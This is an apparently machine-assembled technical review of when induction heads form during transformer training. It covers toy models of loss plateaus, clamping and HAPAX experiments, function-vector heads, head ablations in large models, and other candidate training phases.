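An induction circuit has several parts, and each is nearly useless until the others work. The later head can't match the current token against records that the previous-token head hasn't written yet, and writing those records doesn't lower the loss until a head reads them. The optimiser therefore strengthens each part only slowly at first. As one part improves, improving the others lowers the loss more, so learning speeds up. The loss stays nearly flat for a long time and then falls quickly, although nothing in the training setup changes at that moment.

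### A product of two parts

Let a and b be the strengths of two parts, and suppose the benefit is their product ab, with a maximum of 1. If the loss is ½(1 − ab)², gradient descent with small steps gives:

da/dt = b(1 − ab)

db/dt = a(1 − ab)

Time t is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. At first, ab is tiny and the bracket is close to 1, so each part grows at a rate equal to the other part's size. Starting from a = b = 0.01, both follow 0.01eᵗ, which reaches 1 after ln 100, or about 4.6, time units. Both parts reach only 0.1 halfway through that time, when the benefit is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 per cent of the maximum, and the loss has fallen by only 2 per cent.

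The bracket slows growth towards the end. With it included, the equations give an S-shaped curve for the benefit, which passes one half at 4.6 time units and takes 2.2 time units to rise from 10 to 90 per cent. By contrast, if a part is useful alone, with a loss of ½(1 − a)², learning is fastest at the start and there is no plateau.

The starting size sets the length of the plateau, and adding a third part makes the plateau much longer:

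| Starting size of each part | Two parts: time to half the benefit | Three parts: time to half the benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.3 | 9 |
| 0.01 | 4.6 | 99 |
| 0.001 | 6.9 | 999 |

Reducing the starting size tenfold adds 2.3 time units to the wait with two parts and makes it about ten times longer with three. The rise from 10 to 90 per cent takes about 2 time units in every case in the table. In this model, the starting size therefore strongly affects when the change happens but hardly affects how steep it is.

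### Holding parts of the circuit fixed

The algebra is exact, but it describes two or three numbers, and a network might work differently. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh and colleagues tested the idea on two-layer attention-only transformers with eight heads per layer. Each input contains two images of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then a third image that matches one of the two. The model has to give the matching label, which it can get only from the context because the labels are random in every sequence. The loss settled at ln 2, the loss from guessing between the two labels in view, and later fell quickly to almost zero.

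The team then retrained the network while holding some of its internal activity, from the first training step, at ideal values, a method they call clamping. They left only one head active in the second layer to keep the circuit simple.

| Held at ideal values | Left to learn | Loss curve |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Everything | Plateau, then a fall over about 200,000 iterations |
| One head's attention to the previous token | Everything else | Much the same |
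| The first layer's whole contribution | Matching and copying | Plateau, then a fall over about 75,000 iterations |
| Copying | First layer and matching | Short plateau, then a fall over about 50,000 iterations |
| First layer and copying | Matching | Close to a smooth exponential |
| First layer and matching | Copying | Smooth exponential |

The plateau nearly disappears only when the network has a single part left to learn, as the product model predicts. This evidence is causal, because the team changed the training process and the shape of the curve changed as a result. However, some of the speed-up comes from an easier task, because with the first layer clamped, the network also doesn't have to learn to separate that layer's output from the other information in the residual stream.

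Singh and colleagues also tracked the copying step in an ordinary run by supplying perfect matching at each checkpoint and measuring the loss. Copying appeared abruptly, even though it develops smoothly when it is the only thing left to learn. An abrupt curve for one component of a large model therefore doesn't show that the component would develop abruptly on its own, since its development may have depended on the model learning something else first.

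Harder tasks also lengthen the delay. Matching took longer to learn with more classes of image, and copying took longer with more labels. *The emergence of sparse attention* (2025) measured a similar delay on associative recall, in which a model sees a list of pairs and has to complete one of them. The delay grew as the 0.79th power of the vocabulary size and the 2.25th power of the number of pairs, so doubling the vocabulary makes it about 1.7 times longer and doubling the pairs makes it about 4.8 times longer. If a developer trains a larger model with the same vocabulary and context length, neither effect gives a reason to expect the transition to move.

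### Simpler strategies on the way

A model can often do something useful before its induction circuit works. Two studies disagree about whether this helps.

In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024) trained two-layer attention-only transformers on Markov chains, random sequences in which each token depends only on the one before it. The chains used two or three different tokens, and every sequence had its own random transition probabilities. To predict well, the model has to count what followed the current token earlier in the sequence, which is a statistical form of induction.

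The models first gave every token the same probability. They then learned to predict each token according to how often it had appeared in the context. After that, they improved only slightly for a long time before switching abruptly to the correct pair statistics. One-layer models never made the switch. Models trained on three-token patterns passed through four such stages.

To find out whether the intermediate solution helped models reach the final one, Edelman and colleagues trained other models on chains in which overall token frequencies carry no information. These models learned the pair statistics much faster and without a long plateau, even when tested on the original kind of chain. The first preprint of *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* concluded that the simpler solution "may delay" the final one, while the abstract of a later workshop version states the delay as a finding.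 The cautious wording seems better, because the altered chains might also be more informative training examples, which could itself speed up learning.

The team's mathematical analysis of a simplified model suggests how the delay arises. After one gradient step, the second layer already tends to match identical tokens, but the first layer attends most strongly to the current position. The first layer attends most strongly to the previous token only after the second step, once the second layer has made some progress. This is the same dependence as in the product model. However, the simplified model spends little or no time on the frequency-based solution, so the analysis explains the order of learning better than it explains the long plateau.

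Reddy (2024), in *The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning*, found that a simpler strategy can help a network learn induction. His network had two attention layers with one head each, followed by a classifier. It saw eight items with their labels and had to label a ninth. There were 32 possible labels, so the network could improve by guessing one of the labels in its context, and it did this before the induction head formed abruptly. Reddy then removed the benefit of guessing by using only eight labels, all of which appeared in every context. Only two of six runs learned induction, and the other four settled on a worse solution.

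His simplified description of the circuit has three strengths, written here as p for attention to the previous token, m for matching and c for the classifier's use of the retrieved label. With N pairs in the context, the evidence for the right label over the other labels in view is:

y = m × eᵖ / (eᵖ + N)

evidence = c × (eʸ − 1) / (eʸ + 2N)

For N = 8, the fraction that multiplies c is 0 when p = 5 and m = 0, about 0.04 when p = 0 and m = 5, and 0.87 when both are 5. The exponentials come from the softmax, which turns attention scores into weights, and they make the change more abrupt than the product alone would.

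The two results are compatible if a simpler strategy's effect on the transition depends on which part of the model it trains. Guessing among the labels in the context raises c, which induction also needs, whereas counting token frequencies trains the first layer to look at the current token, which is no use for induction. Many simple strategies of both kinds improve predictions on ordinary text. A large model that learns them sooner could reach the transition earlier or later, and we can't tell which from either experiment. Reddy also notes that language models often share weights between their input and output, which might raise c from the start and make the slow first phase unnecessary.

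### A threshold in the amount of data

In *Phase Transitions in Attention*, Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026) derived an abrupt change for one part of the circuit, the previous-token head, which they call a copy head. Their network has one layer and one head, and must output the previous token at each position. They describe the head's attention with an order parameter, a single number that summarises the state of the whole system. If the head puts a share s of its attention on the previous token and spreads the rest evenly over all L positions, the order parameter is s√L, which is zero for even attention and √L for perfect copying.

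The theory is Bayesian. It asks which attention pattern is most probable after training on P sequences, given a prior preference for small weights. Two patterns compete, one close to even attention and the other close to copying. As P grows, copying overtakes even attention, and the most probable value of s jumps from one to the other. Physicists call such a jump a first-order phase transition. For long sequences, the threshold grows as:

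P* ~ L ln²L

The constant depends on the vocabulary size, the assumed noise and the scale of the weights. With 25 positions and five tokens, the theory predicts a jump at about 300 training sequences, and networks trained with the Adam optimiser jumped at about the same point. With linear attention, which omits the softmax, copying developed gradually, so in this setting the softmax determines whether the change is abrupt.

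The jump appears even though the derivation assumes an infinitely wide network, which counts against the idea that width alone smooths the change. But P is the size of a fixed dataset, and each point on the curve is a separate network trained on its own dataset. The theory doesn't follow one network through training, so its threshold can't be converted into a step number in a language-model run.

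Lavie and colleagues argue that a first-order transition gives no advance signal, which makes the start of copying "intrinsically unpredictable from observable quantities". This is too strong, because their own formula predicts the threshold. Singh and colleagues found that clamping one head's attention to the previous token made little difference, which also casts some doubt on how much the previous-token head matters for timing. Their sequences had only five tokens, though, and finding the previous token may be harder in a context of thousands.

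### More heads

Anthropic's full-scale series went from 32 heads to 1,600. One common argument is that more heads give more chances of a lucky start. Another is that heads will form at different times and so spread the change out.

In the two-part model, a lucky start shortens the plateau only slightly. If starting strengths follow a normal distribution, the best of 10,000 candidate circuits typically starts about 1.5 times as strong as the best of 100. That shortens the plateau by ln 1.5, or about 0.4 time units, out of a total of several. In a three-part model, starting 1.5 times as strong in every part would shorten the plateau by about a third.

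Heads that do the same job also add up, and this can matter more. Suppose each head i contributes aᵢbᵢ, with its two parts equal, and let S be the total benefit. If the loss is ½(1 − S)², then:

dS/dt = 2S(1 − S)

This equation describes a single head. A hundred heads that all start at 0.01 reach half the benefit after 2.3 time units instead of 4.6, but the rise still takes 2.2 units. Adding heads that do the same job therefore makes the change happen earlier without smoothing it. If the network scales down each head's contribution as heads are added, the change may happen no earlier than with a single head.

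Singh and colleagues saw the shift when they trained with only one of the eight second-layer heads active. Every head could learn the task, but always later than the full network did. The equation keeps the heads in the same order throughout, but in their experiments the head that emerged second in the full network was the third slowest when trained alone. Heads must therefore help or hinder one another in ways that simple addition leaves out.

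Staggering smooths the total only if heads do different jobs, so that one head's success doesn't remove the reason for another to grow. If many independent circuits started at strengths between 0.001 and 0.1, the midpoints of their rises would spread over 4.6 time units, about twice the width of each rise, and the total would climb noticeably more slowly than any single circuit. Some of this may happen in language models, since Xu's count of heads above the noise floor in Pythia 1B kept growing after the first strong head formed.

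### Wider networks

Width could also delay the change. The overlap between a random starting direction and any particular useful direction shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the network's width. A network 100 times wider would then start with parts a tenth as large, which adds 2.3 time units in the two-part model. Whether this happens depends on how the developer scales the initial weights and learning rates with width.

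The maximal update parameterisation (µP) is designed to keep changes to a network's internal features about the same size at every width. Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023), in *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*, trained networks with µP, including GPT-2-type models on the web text collection C4. Early in training, the loss curves for different widths were nearly identical. Later, the narrower models fell behind, while the wider ones stayed together for longer. For one full pass through Wikitext-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, the curves kept changing with width until a width of around 4,000. Attention patterns also became nearly identical as width grew.

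The induction transition comes early in a large training run, when the loss curves for models of different widths agree best. If the loss follows the same curve at every large width, any bump in it should also be the same. Vyas and colleagues suggest that infinitely wide networks may help explain how induction heads emerge, but they didn't measure induction heads. They also kept the number of heads fixed, so their wider models had larger heads rather than more of them. The agreement between widths didn't hold under at least one other scaling scheme.

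In *Infinite Limits of Multi-head Transformer Dynamics*, Bordelon, Chaudhry and Pehlevan (2024) worked out theoretically how transformers behave as their attention heads grow in size or in number. When the heads become infinitely large under µP, all heads in a layer follow the same path and act as one head. In small vision transformers, they confirmed that differences between heads shrink as the heads get larger. When the number of heads grows and their size stays fixed, the heads remain different, but the distribution of their behavior settles and the network's output follows a predictable path.

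Once a model has enough heads, adding more should stop changing how spread out in time their formation is, so the total curve should settle into a fixed shape instead of getting ever smoother. A predictable path can still be steep, like the S-shaped curve of the product model. However, Bordelon and colleagues hold the number of training steps fixed as the network grows, so their result doesn't cover a plateau that lengthens with width.

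### From toy models to language models

It is still a conjecture that these interacting parts make the transition abrupt in models with billions of parameters. The clamping results come from two-layer networks on a task with a single correct strategy, where the loss can't fall far until induction works. A language model has thousands of other things to learn at the same time, and it has MLPs and many more layers to learn them with. Aoyama and colleagues found that size doesn't significantly affect when the rise starts, as one would expect from the width results, but this doesn't establish whether size affects how steep the rise is.

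The competing accounts lead to different predictions about steepness. If most induction heads perform the same function, the rise should take the same amount of accumulated learning rate in a model with 1,600 heads as in one with 100. If they perform different functions, it should take more in the larger model, at least until there are so many heads that adding more no longer changes the curve's shape. Testing this requires adding heads while keeping their size, the data, the batch size and the warm-up the same, and saving enough checkpoints to measure the width of the rise.

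Clamping could test the cause more directly. An experimenter could supply ideal previous-token information to a billion-parameter model from the first step and see whether the plateau shortens. Olsson and colleagues did something similar on a small scale in their smeared-key experiment. Their one-layer model went through a transition that ordinary one-layer models never show, and their two-layer model went through its transition earlier. Singh and colleagues estimate that each clamped step takes about three times as much compute as measuring an existing checkpoint, though clamped networks may need far fewer steps.

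## How much in-context learning depends on the transition

Induction heads may cause the improvement in in-context learning seen during the transition, or they may only be a marker of it. Olsson and colleagues raised the second possibility, suggesting that many mechanisms that combine heads across layers could form together.

Training a model without rewarding it for copying can help test whether induction heads cause the jump in the in-context learning score or only form at the same time as other mechanisms that do. If induction heads cause the jump, it should disappear. If they only coincide with it, the other mechanisms should still form in the usual window, and much of the jump should remain. Few-shot learning needs a separate test because it could persist in either case.

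### Training without a reward for copying

*In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* describes such an experiment. The team calls its method HAPAX, after *hapax legomenon*, a word that occurs only once in a text. The model trains on ordinary text, but the loss omits every token that completes a pair already seen in the same context. If "Mrs D" occurs twice, the second "D" stays in the input but does not count towards the loss. A "D" that follows a new word does count, because an induction head could not have predicted it.

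The team trained two one-billion-parameter models on 41.7 billion tokens, using Pythia's settings and dataset. One used the ordinary loss and the other used the HAPAX loss, which left out 31.7 per cent of the tokens. They saved checkpoints every 100 steps, or 0.21 billion tokens.

Only one head in the HAPAX model passed 0.8 on prefix matching, compared with 12 in the ordinary model, and the rise was gradual, over 1,800 steps, instead of sudden. At step 5,000, the ordinary model continued a repeated sequence of random tokens correctly 93.7 per cent of the time, and the HAPAX model 13.3 per cent. By the end of training, the HAPAX model's accuracy was still 66 per cent lower than the ordinary model's, but this was a smaller gap than at step 5,000, so it had probably learned to copy somewhat better.

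A control run shows that which tokens are left out matters more than how many. The team trained a third model for 5,000 steps, leaving out the same number of tokens in each context but choosing them at random. Its accuracy on repeated sequences was 93.5 per cent, almost the same as the ordinary model's.

The in-context learning score jumped in the ordinary model but got worse in the HAPAX model. The team repeated the comparison with two other random seeds, different hardware and a different number format. In those runs, the ordinary score peaked at 0.45 nats at step 1,600, after 3.4 billion tokens, and then stayed near 0.42. The HAPAX score stayed near zero until step 1,800 and then became negative.

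### Why some prefix matching remains

Previous-token heads are useful for more than induction. For example, they help a model join the pieces of a word that the tokenizer has split. Once a model has these heads, later heads can match on the information these heads write, even if the loss doesn't reward copying.

To test this, the team took layer 4's output from the ordinary model at step 5,000, which contains previous-token information, and inserted it into the same model with its initial random weights. The highest prefix-matching score rose from 0.076 to 0.122. The three heads that scored highest in this test were also among the five highest at the end of ordinary training, so the initial weights already favored some heads.

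Heads with high prefix-matching scores also did not always copy. Of the ten heads with the highest scores in the HAPAX model, six lowered the probability of the token they should have copied, compared with two in the ordinary model.

Before settling on HAPAX, the team tried to suppress induction heads directly, without changing which tokens counted toward the loss. When they penalised the usual attention pattern, the model learned to copy by attending to a neighboring position instead. They also reset the weights of any head whose score passed 0.3 in a 160-million-parameter model, which then had about three times as many heads near that level as an ordinary model. The models continued to learn copying as long as it lowered the loss.

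### HAPAX also penalises copying

HAPAX not only removes the reward for copying but also penalizes it. After a repeated token A, the loss counts the next token only if that token has never followed A before in the context, so an induction head that copies an earlier continuation is wrong every time the loss counts its prediction. This penalty would explain the heads that suppress the right token and the in-context learning score below zero.

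A more neutral test would leave out every token that comes after a repeated token, whether or not copying would predict it correctly. But Pythia's dataset is so repetitive that only about a third of the text would still count.

### Which tasks held up and which got worse

The team tested the models on 34 few-shot tasks they call abstractive because the model must produce an answer rather than find it in the input. Each prompt contained five examples. In some of these tasks, such as judging whether a review is positive, the same few answers recur, so a model can do fairly well by copying an answer from the examples. The team therefore ran a second version in which no example had the same answer as the test question.

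The table gives average accuracy in per cent for the models with a billion parameters:

| Tasks | Ordinary | HAPAX | Ordinary, right answer not in examples | HAPAX, right answer not in examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters and capitals (8) | 28.6 | 27.3 | 25.7 | 31.7 |
| Word forms and meanings (4) | 30.3 | 39.8 | 30.3 | 39.9 |
| Facts (11) | 18.1 | 18.8 | 12.4 | 21.4 |
| Translating words (8) | 4.3 | 6.1 | 4.3 | 6.1 |
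| Questions about whole sentences (3) | 39.2 | 9.4 | 4.7 | 18.1 |
| All (34) | 20.6 | 19.5 | 15.1 | 22.1 |

The HAPAX model did better at putting verbs into the past tense (78.2 against 55.3 per cent), forming plurals (76.6 against 63.9) and naming capital cities (42.3 against 29.6). In the standard version, it did much worse at judging sentiment (17.4 against 64.6), sorting news stories by topic (5.6 against 32.7) and naming a musician's instrument (1.4 against 23.9).

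In tasks with two labels, the second version favors a model that avoids repetition, because all five examples show the same wrong label. This may partly explain the HAPAX model's 7-point lead across all tasks. The word-form and translation tasks are better evidence, because their answers rarely recur and each model scores almost the same in both versions. The HAPAX model did better on both groups of tasks, although translation accuracy was very low.

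Its largest losses were on extractive tasks, where the answer is in the input. It was significantly worse on 23 of 28 such tasks and significantly better on one. Its accuracy at repeating the first of five words fell from 95.6 to 17.1 per cent, and its accuracy at finding a person's name in a sentence fell from 72.0 to 19.9 per cent.

The results were similar for a pair of models with 2.8 billion parameters, trained on 52.4 billion tokens. In the standard version of the abstractive tasks, accuracy was 25.2 per cent with HAPAX and 23.0 with the ordinary loss. The HAPAX model was worse on all 28 extractive tasks.

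A stricter variant at a billion parameters reduced overall performance more. It also left out tokens that completed a pair similar to an earlier one, which removed 52.5 per cent of tokens from the loss. Accuracy on the abstractive tasks fell to 10.9 per cent, although the translation score rose to 7.9. The team suggests that the stricter rule also removes useful training unrelated to copying, so the overall drop is hard to interpret.

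The timing also counts against a close link between the transition and abstractive learning. In the runs with other seeds, accuracy on abstractive tasks whose examples did not contain the right answer stayed below 3 per cent until step 3,000 with either loss, then rose in both models at the same time. Step 3,000 was 1,400 steps, or 2.9 billion tokens, after the in-context learning score peaked in the ordinary models.

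### The jump comes from ordinary text and ordinary loss

The HAPAX and ordinary models had the same size, architecture, training settings and training text. The loss bump and the jump in the score disappear in the HAPAX models, whose loss doesn't reward predicting repeated text, so the shared features aren't enough to produce the transition without that reward.

A bump in a large run is a result of training on ordinary text with the ordinary loss, not a general property of large transformers. The reward for copying persists as models grow, which is a reason to expect larger models to learn it too, but the reward alone doesn't determine how abruptly they learn. If a large run shows no bump, the developer should check whether the data or the loss has removed the reward before attributing the result to size.

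The team also recalculated the in-context learning score using only passages where copying could predict neither the 50th nor the 500th token. The score no longer jumped, even in the ordinary model. This is strong evidence against induction heads being only a marker, because other mechanisms that formed in the same window and helped with new text should have raised this score too. Copying makes some of these tokens harder to predict, such as "Potter" after "Mrs", which could still hide a small gain.

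The ordinary models also provide evidence about scale. At 2.8 billion parameters, the score without copyable tokens grew gradually, which the team contrasts with the ordinary score. This suggests that the ordinary score still rises abruptly in a multi-billion-parameter model. The checkpoints in this run were also much closer together than those of Anthropic's largest models, assuming the team saved them as often as in the smaller run. The team doesn't report how many steps the rise took at this size.

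### Adding more copying to the data

If stronger induction heads improved few-shot learning, adding repeated text to the training data should help. Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, tested this in models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters. They inserted snippets of 20 random tokens followed by the same 20 tokens. At the start of training, a snippet came before half of the natural passages, and this share fell steadily to zero by the end. All models of a given size used the same compute.

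The snippets reliably increased induction-head activity but not few-shot performance. Across 14 standard benchmarks, the 0.5-billion-parameter model averaged 23.9 per cent with the snippets and 23.6 without them. On a set of simple tasks such as capitalising a word, the 1-billion-parameter model did best when trained on natural text alone. A benefit would be hard to detect at such low benchmark scores, so the result is weaker evidence than HAPAX.

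Sabry and Belz also disabled the top 2 per cent of induction heads in each layer of the trained models. This harmed few-shot performance more than disabling the same number of random heads, and the relative drop was largest in models trained only on natural text. The extra copying practice had apparently spread copying over more heads without making the model more capable overall. The number of strong induction heads in a model is therefore a poor guide to how much the model depends on them.

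### Function-vector heads

If induction heads don't account for few-shot learning, function-vector heads are the leading alternative. Yin and Steinhardt identified them by what they contribute to a task:

1. They gave the model ten examples of a task and recorded a head's average output over many such prompts.
2. They shuffled the answers among the examples, so that the prompt no longer showed the task.
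3. They replaced the head's output on the shuffled prompt with the recorded average, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose.

The function-vector score is this rise, averaged over tasks:

FV score = p(right answer, with replacement) − p(right answer, without replacement)

In seven of the 12 models, the top 2 per cent of heads by function-vector score and the top 2 per cent by induction score had no heads in common. In the other five, they overlapped by 5 to 15 per cent. But the scores are related. In most models, the leading function-vector heads ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction.

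When Yin and Steinhardt disabled the top induction heads without controlling for their overlap with function-vector heads, few-shot accuracy fell further than when they disabled random heads. Sparing the leading function-vector heads removed most of this difference in the larger models. Disabling function-vector heads while sparing the leading induction heads still caused a large drop. The gap between the effects of disabling each kind of head widened with model size, and in the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, the effects were similar.

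The comparison slightly favors function-vector heads because they are chosen for their effect on few-shot answers, whereas the induction score measures only attention on random tokens. The team reduced this advantage by using 26 tasks to choose these heads and 19 others to test them. However, the control can't separate the two functions within one head. If a function-vector head also performs induction on the examples, leaving it intact also preserves its induction.

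### Which kind forms first

Induction heads formed before function-vector heads in all seven Pythia models that Yin and Steinhardt followed, which had 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Induction scores rose sharply at about step 1,000, or 2.1 billion tokens. Function-vector scores began to rise at around step 16,000, or 34 billion tokens, and kept rising gradually until training ended at step 143,000. These timings are approximate because the study used only eight checkpoints per model.

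Many heads that ended as function-vector heads had high induction scores early in training, and these scores fell as their function-vector scores rose. The change went in only one direction, since none of the heads that ended as leading induction heads had been strong function-vector heads earlier.

The team offers two possible explanations. Induction heads might be an early version of function-vector heads, and models might gradually replace this early version with something better. This explains why induction heads appear first, but not why some function-vector heads never had high induction scores. Alternatively, some heads might combine induction with another mechanism, and their induction scores might fall as the other mechanism takes up more of their attention. This does not explain well why disabling function-vector heads with little induction behavior considerably reduced few-shot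 accuracy.

Yin and Steinhardt proposed removing induction heads during training to test the first explanation, and HAPAX comes close to doing so. Function-vector heads and concept induction heads still formed in the HAPAX model, and the function-vector heads contributed more to abstractive tasks than the heads with high prefix-matching scores did. Strong induction heads therefore don't seem to be a necessary first step, although the weak prefix matching that remained could have helped.

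Function-vector heads can't fully explain when few-shot learning begins, either. In Pythia, few-shot accuracy started to improve around when induction heads formed, long before step 16,000. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that this early improvement comes from induction heads. In the HAPAX runs, however, accuracy on abstractive tasks began to rise at step 3,000 even without the usual transition, which points to a different explanation for those tasks. Part of the early improvement in Pythia could come from tasks where copying an answer from the examples helps. Function-vector heads could also start to matter before their scores are high enough to notice.

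### Disabling heads in larger finished models

The evidence above 7 billion parameters comes from fully trained models, so it concerns what induction heads do, not how they formed. In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, Crosbie and Shutova disabled the 1 or 3 per cent of heads with the highest prefix-matching scores in Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. As a control, they disabled the same number of randomly chosen heads in the same layers.

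In one task, the model saw ten strings of four letters and had to label another. Strings that repeated a pair, such as "X H X H", had the label "Foo", and random strings had the label "Bar". In a harder task with 20 examples, the model had to assign one of four meaningless labels to pairs of words such as a fruit and an animal. The table gives accuracy in per cent:

| Model and task | All heads working | Top 1% of induction heads disabled | Random 1% disabled | Top 3% of induction heads disabled | Random 3% disabled |
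|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, letters | 91.3 | 59.7 | 85.9 | 51.5 | 79.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, word pairs | 78.3 | 55.2 | 76.5 | 40.8 | 71.4 |
| InternLM2-20B, letters | 88.1 | 73.4 | 86.9 | 72.5 | 84.1 |
| InternLM2-20B, word pairs | 77.3 | 67.9 | 76.8 | 41.3 | 73.1 |

In Llama-3-8B, 1 per cent of the heads is only about ten. Disabling them also reduced how much the model gained from examples on ordinary language tasks. When judging whether sentences were subjective, the model lost 63.8 per cent of the gain from ten examples, compared with 11.8 per cent when the researchers disabled random heads. A hate-speech task did not show the same pattern.

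Crosbie and Shutova then left the heads active but stopped them from attending to tokens that had followed similar tokens earlier. On the letter and word tasks, this hurt performance about as much as disabling the heads in Llama-3-8B, and usually more in InternLM2-20B. The heads therefore seem to use an induction-like pattern on these tasks, and the pattern can match categories such as fruit as well as identical tokens.

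The experiments don't control for overlap with function-vector heads, so some of the damage could come from heads that do both jobs. The choice of tasks also matters, because in the letter and word tasks the model can succeed by finding the right label in the prompt and copying it, unless the sampled examples omit that label. HAPAX models also did worst on tasks of this kind.

In *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning*, Bansal, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2022) studied OPT-66B, a larger model with 66 billion parameters and 4,608 heads. They estimated each head's importance from how sensitive the loss on 14 tasks was to the head's output. They then removed heads in order, starting with the least important. Average accuracy changed little until about 70 per cent of the heads were gone.

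A small group of heads scored highly on both prefix matching and copying, and these overlapped with the important ones. When Bansal and colleagues removed the least important 20 per cent of heads, most of the model's total prefix matching remained, but the total fell steeply once they removed more than 40 per cent. Average accuracy held up until well past that point, so much of the prefix matching may be unnecessary for these tasks. The comparison is inexact because the accuracy results used a separate ranking of heads for each task.

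The results show that induction heads exist at 66 billion parameters and tend to be among the heads that matter for the tasks. The team never disabled induction heads as a group, so the experiments did not test whether the model needs them.

### The critics and the reply

Critics argue against the transition's importance on the grounds that few-shot learning depends mostly on other heads and that models can still perform abstractive tasks when the transition does not occur. A defender of the original study can reply that it measured the fall in loss along the context, not few-shot accuracy. On that measure, the critics' own results support the study, both in Yin and Steinhardt's ablations and in HAPAX, which removed the jump entirely.

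This reply works for the in-context learning score. The jump in the score appears to come mainly from copying, and induction heads are a cause of it, not just a sign that it has happened. But the reply doesn't support the broader suggestion that in-context learning in general begins at the transition. Although some induction heads help with translation and abstract patterns, that doesn't show that these abilities depended on a sudden change early in training.

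Critics can also understate the transition's importance. Finding a name in a passage or reusing a variable in code is a real ability, and models without the transition were much worse at tasks like these. Although a model can learn abstractive tasks without strong induction heads, ordinary models may not learn them that way. When the HAPAX team disabled just two previous-token heads in the ordinary model, its accuracy dropped almost to zero, while the HAPAX models lost accuracy more gradually. Ordinary training may therefore make few-shot learning depend on parts of the induction circuit, even though a model trained differently can do without them. The largest model in these training experiments has 2.8 billion parameters, so it remains open whether much larger models develop the same dependence.

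## Which other changes in large training runs are discrete

Another change counts as a discrete stage only if it is short compared with the training before and after it and recurs across training runs and model sizes. Two further checks are whether the checkpoints are close enough together to show how long the change took, and whether the total loss changes at the same time.

The induction transition passes all four checks in small models. It has not yet been shown to pass them all at 13 billion parameters, because the checkpoints are too far apart. Most of the other candidates have weaker evidence.

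### From word frequency to longer phrases

Early in training, a language model's predictions mostly reflect how common each word is. Later they depend more on which words tend to follow which. Researchers describe these patterns with n-grams, which are runs of n words. A word's n-gram probability is how often it follows the previous n − 1 words in the training data. For n = 1, this is the word's frequency.

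Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, compared these n-gram probabilities with the predictions of 1,418 checkpoints of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. The test words came from web sentences absent from the models' training data. During training, the predictions' correlation with word frequency peaked first, then their correlation with the probabilities of word pairs, and so on towards five-word sequences. As the predictions correlated more with longer n-grams, they correlated less with shorter ones, and this shift was greater in larger models.

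The team then fitted each model's log-probabilities with three predictors:

log p = a × log(word frequency) + b × log(5-gram probability) + c × (similarity to the context) + constant

Similarity measures how close a word's meaning is to the average meaning of the words before it. In the first phase, a climbs steeply from about zero while b stays flat or dips slightly. In the second, a falls and b rises. In the third, the coefficients change more slowly and begin to stabilise.

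At the peak of a, the three predictors account for 86 to 98 per cent of the variance in the log-probabilities, depending on the model. The paper's headline figure of "up to 98%" therefore applies to one moment early in training. The fit then drops sharply but doesn't fall below 50 per cent, even in the largest models.

The order of the phases recurs more widely than any other pattern discussed here. Michaelov and colleagues trained six transformers, six Mamba models (a state-space architecture) and six RWKV models (a recurrent architecture) on the same text in the same order. From step 80 onwards, the models' predictions correlated at 0.93 or more, even across architectures. The researchers suggest that learning to predict the next word may be enough to make any model go through this sequence of phases.

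A model can learn things in a fixed order without learning them in discrete stages. A given five-word phrase is much rarer than a given word, so a model that learned steadily from its training data would still learn word frequencies before longer phrases.

The boundaries between the phases are turning points in a curve, which smooth processes can also produce. Suppose a model's reliance on word frequency after t steps is (1 − e^(−t/100)) × e^(−t/2,000). The first factor describes learning the frequencies, and the second describes the later decline in reliance on them. Their product peaks at step 304, although neither process changes abruptly at that step.

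The number of checkpoints also provides little evidence about large models. The team's own 18 models have 1,314 checkpoints in total, but none of them has more than 169 million parameters. The repeated Pythia runs stop at 410 million parameters. Larger models have one run each, and the spacing of Pythia's public checkpoints limits how finely these models can be analyzed.

The sequence of n-gram phases seems to be separate from the induction transition. Mamba and RWKV go through the same phases, even though they have no attention heads and so can't form induction heads. The timing also differs. The models trained on OpenWebText used about 0.5 million tokens per step, a quarter of Pythia's number, and generally reached the phases in fewer steps than Pythia. Induction heads should need more steps with the smaller batch. Aoyama and colleagues saw them start at about step 810 with that batch size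 and context length, twice the number their formula gives for Pythia. This comparison is indirect because nobody measured the n-gram phases and the induction heads in the same runs.

### Attention sinks

Xu counted a head as an attention sink if its attention to the first token was at least 30 times a baseline. On a 256-token input, this threshold is at most about 12 per cent of the head's attention, so the count includes heads that still attend mainly to other tokens.

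In OLMo 1B, 7.4 per cent of heads met this criterion after 117 billion tokens and 70.3 per cent after 264 billion. Xu calls this a sharp phase transition and contrasts it with gradual growth in Pythia 1B and OLMoE. But the two checkpoints are 147 billion tokens, or 70,000 steps, apart, which is too far to establish that the jump is sharp, and Xu acknowledges that the change could be sharper or smoother than it looks.

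The contrast between the models also depends on the axis. The table gives the average rate of growth between checkpoints, in percentage points of all heads:

| Model | Interval, in tokens | Share of heads that are sinks | Points per billion tokens | Points per doubling of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | 117B to 264B | 7.4% to 70.3% | 0.43 | 54 |
| OLMoE | 20B to 104B | 3.5% to 42.2% | 0.46 | 16 |
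| Pythia 1B | 6.3B to 21B | 10.9% to 29.7% | 1.3 | 11 |
| Pythia 1B | 21B to 80B | 29.7% to 46.1% | 0.28 | 9 |

Per token, OLMo 1B's jump is no faster than OLMoE's growth and a third as fast as Pythia's early growth. It stands out only on a logarithmic axis. The jump is short compared with the 2.8 trillion tokens of training that follow, but the available upper bound on its length is more tokens than all the training before it.

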